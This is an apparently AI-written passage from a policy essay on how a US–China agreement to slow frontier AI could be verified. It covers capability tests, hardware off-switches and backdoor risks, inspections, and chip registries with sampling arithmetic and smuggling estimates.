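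| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's own records of what its staff and AI agents did with the model |
| OpenAI's shared limits | A trustworthy test of each laboratory's best model, and evidence that it has no better one |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | Unclear until the governments say what the guardrails are |

OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. In principle, an inspector could measure this on text the developer had not seen, inside a sealed environment that kept the weights secret. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could also submit an older model and hide a better one. A compute provider's records might expose this by showing that the laboratory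 had recently used far more compute than the submitted model needed.

Neither company's proposal included licensed compute providers, and neither government has endorsed the idea. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is still the clearest support for it from a large AI company.

China also has reason to doubt the motives behind a slowdown. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that China Daily, a state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to blunt China's progress. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Better inspections wouldn't remove this objection, since even a perfectly verified freeze would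 favour whoever was ahead when it began.

China has relevant experience. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Chinese regulators already require developers to register and test models, and suggests that the two countries discuss general approaches to testing if sharing technical details is too risky. Such talks would be a more modest start than inspections, but the two governments might agree to them.

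### Objections about sovereignty and spying

A country that imported chips with off-switches would give someone else power over its hospitals and banks as well as its AI developers. Ansari thinks better engineering alone can't remove this objection. The IAEA has no comparable power, since it can report a problem at a reactor but can't turn the reactor off.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could share control of the rules, and they would design the self-destruct mechanism so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But the required software updates could act much like an off-switch. If every government in the group had to approve each update, any one of them could stop all the chips by blocking updates until the current software expired. If updates needed only a majority, that majority could switch off everyone else's chips by withholding them. It would be safer to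 use the hardware only to produce evidence and let governments decide how to respond. This would be slower, but it is closer to what countries already accept from nuclear inspectors.

Fear of spying has held up inspections before. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site visits obstructed Cold War arms control, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors could open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without needing to read any code.

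The monitoring equipment could itself be used to spy. Ansari thinks governments pose a more serious threat by adding a backdoor during design or manufacture than by tampering with individual chips, because such a backdoor could affect a whole production run. Chinese officials would have reason to worry about this if American companies designed the equipment. Petrie and colleagues would publish the designs and let all parties monitor the supply chain. MIRI would repeat the sampled computations on several different kinds of trusted computer, so a backdoor in one of them would be less useful. Both are good answers in principle, but each side's intelligence agencies would have to be convinced.

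Belfield expects espionage concerns and existing chip controls to keep China out of the agency, at least initially. An agency of American allies could still make its members' rules more consistent, but it couldn't verify a slowdown agreed between the United States and China.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Scholefield and colleagues think customs and financial records are the most practical way to look for a secret data centre, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then special hardware.

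A chip registry would give inspectors a list to work from. Belfield says that it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Suppose the registry lists a million chips in one country, and the government has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

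1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Inspectors would need to ask for about 1,150 chips to have the same chance of noticing that 2,600 were missing. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, so operators would have to keep broken ones or prove they had destroyed them.

But a registry can't track chips that were never added to it. C4ADS estimated in 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but this newer estimate suggests otherwise. If the restricted chips were as efficient as H100s, there would be about 1.4 million of them, and together they could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Inspectors would have to find these chips as well as register new ones, and the registry would also need to include chips that China makes itself.

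A frontier training run still needs a very large number of advanced chips. The researcher Mueller, the strongest sceptic Ansari cites, therefore goes too far for now in regarding AI compute as "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling computing in general. But Ansari warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Tamper-resistant counters would still record the work of chips in scattered locations, though on the timetable Ansari cites, they may not be common until the early 2030s.
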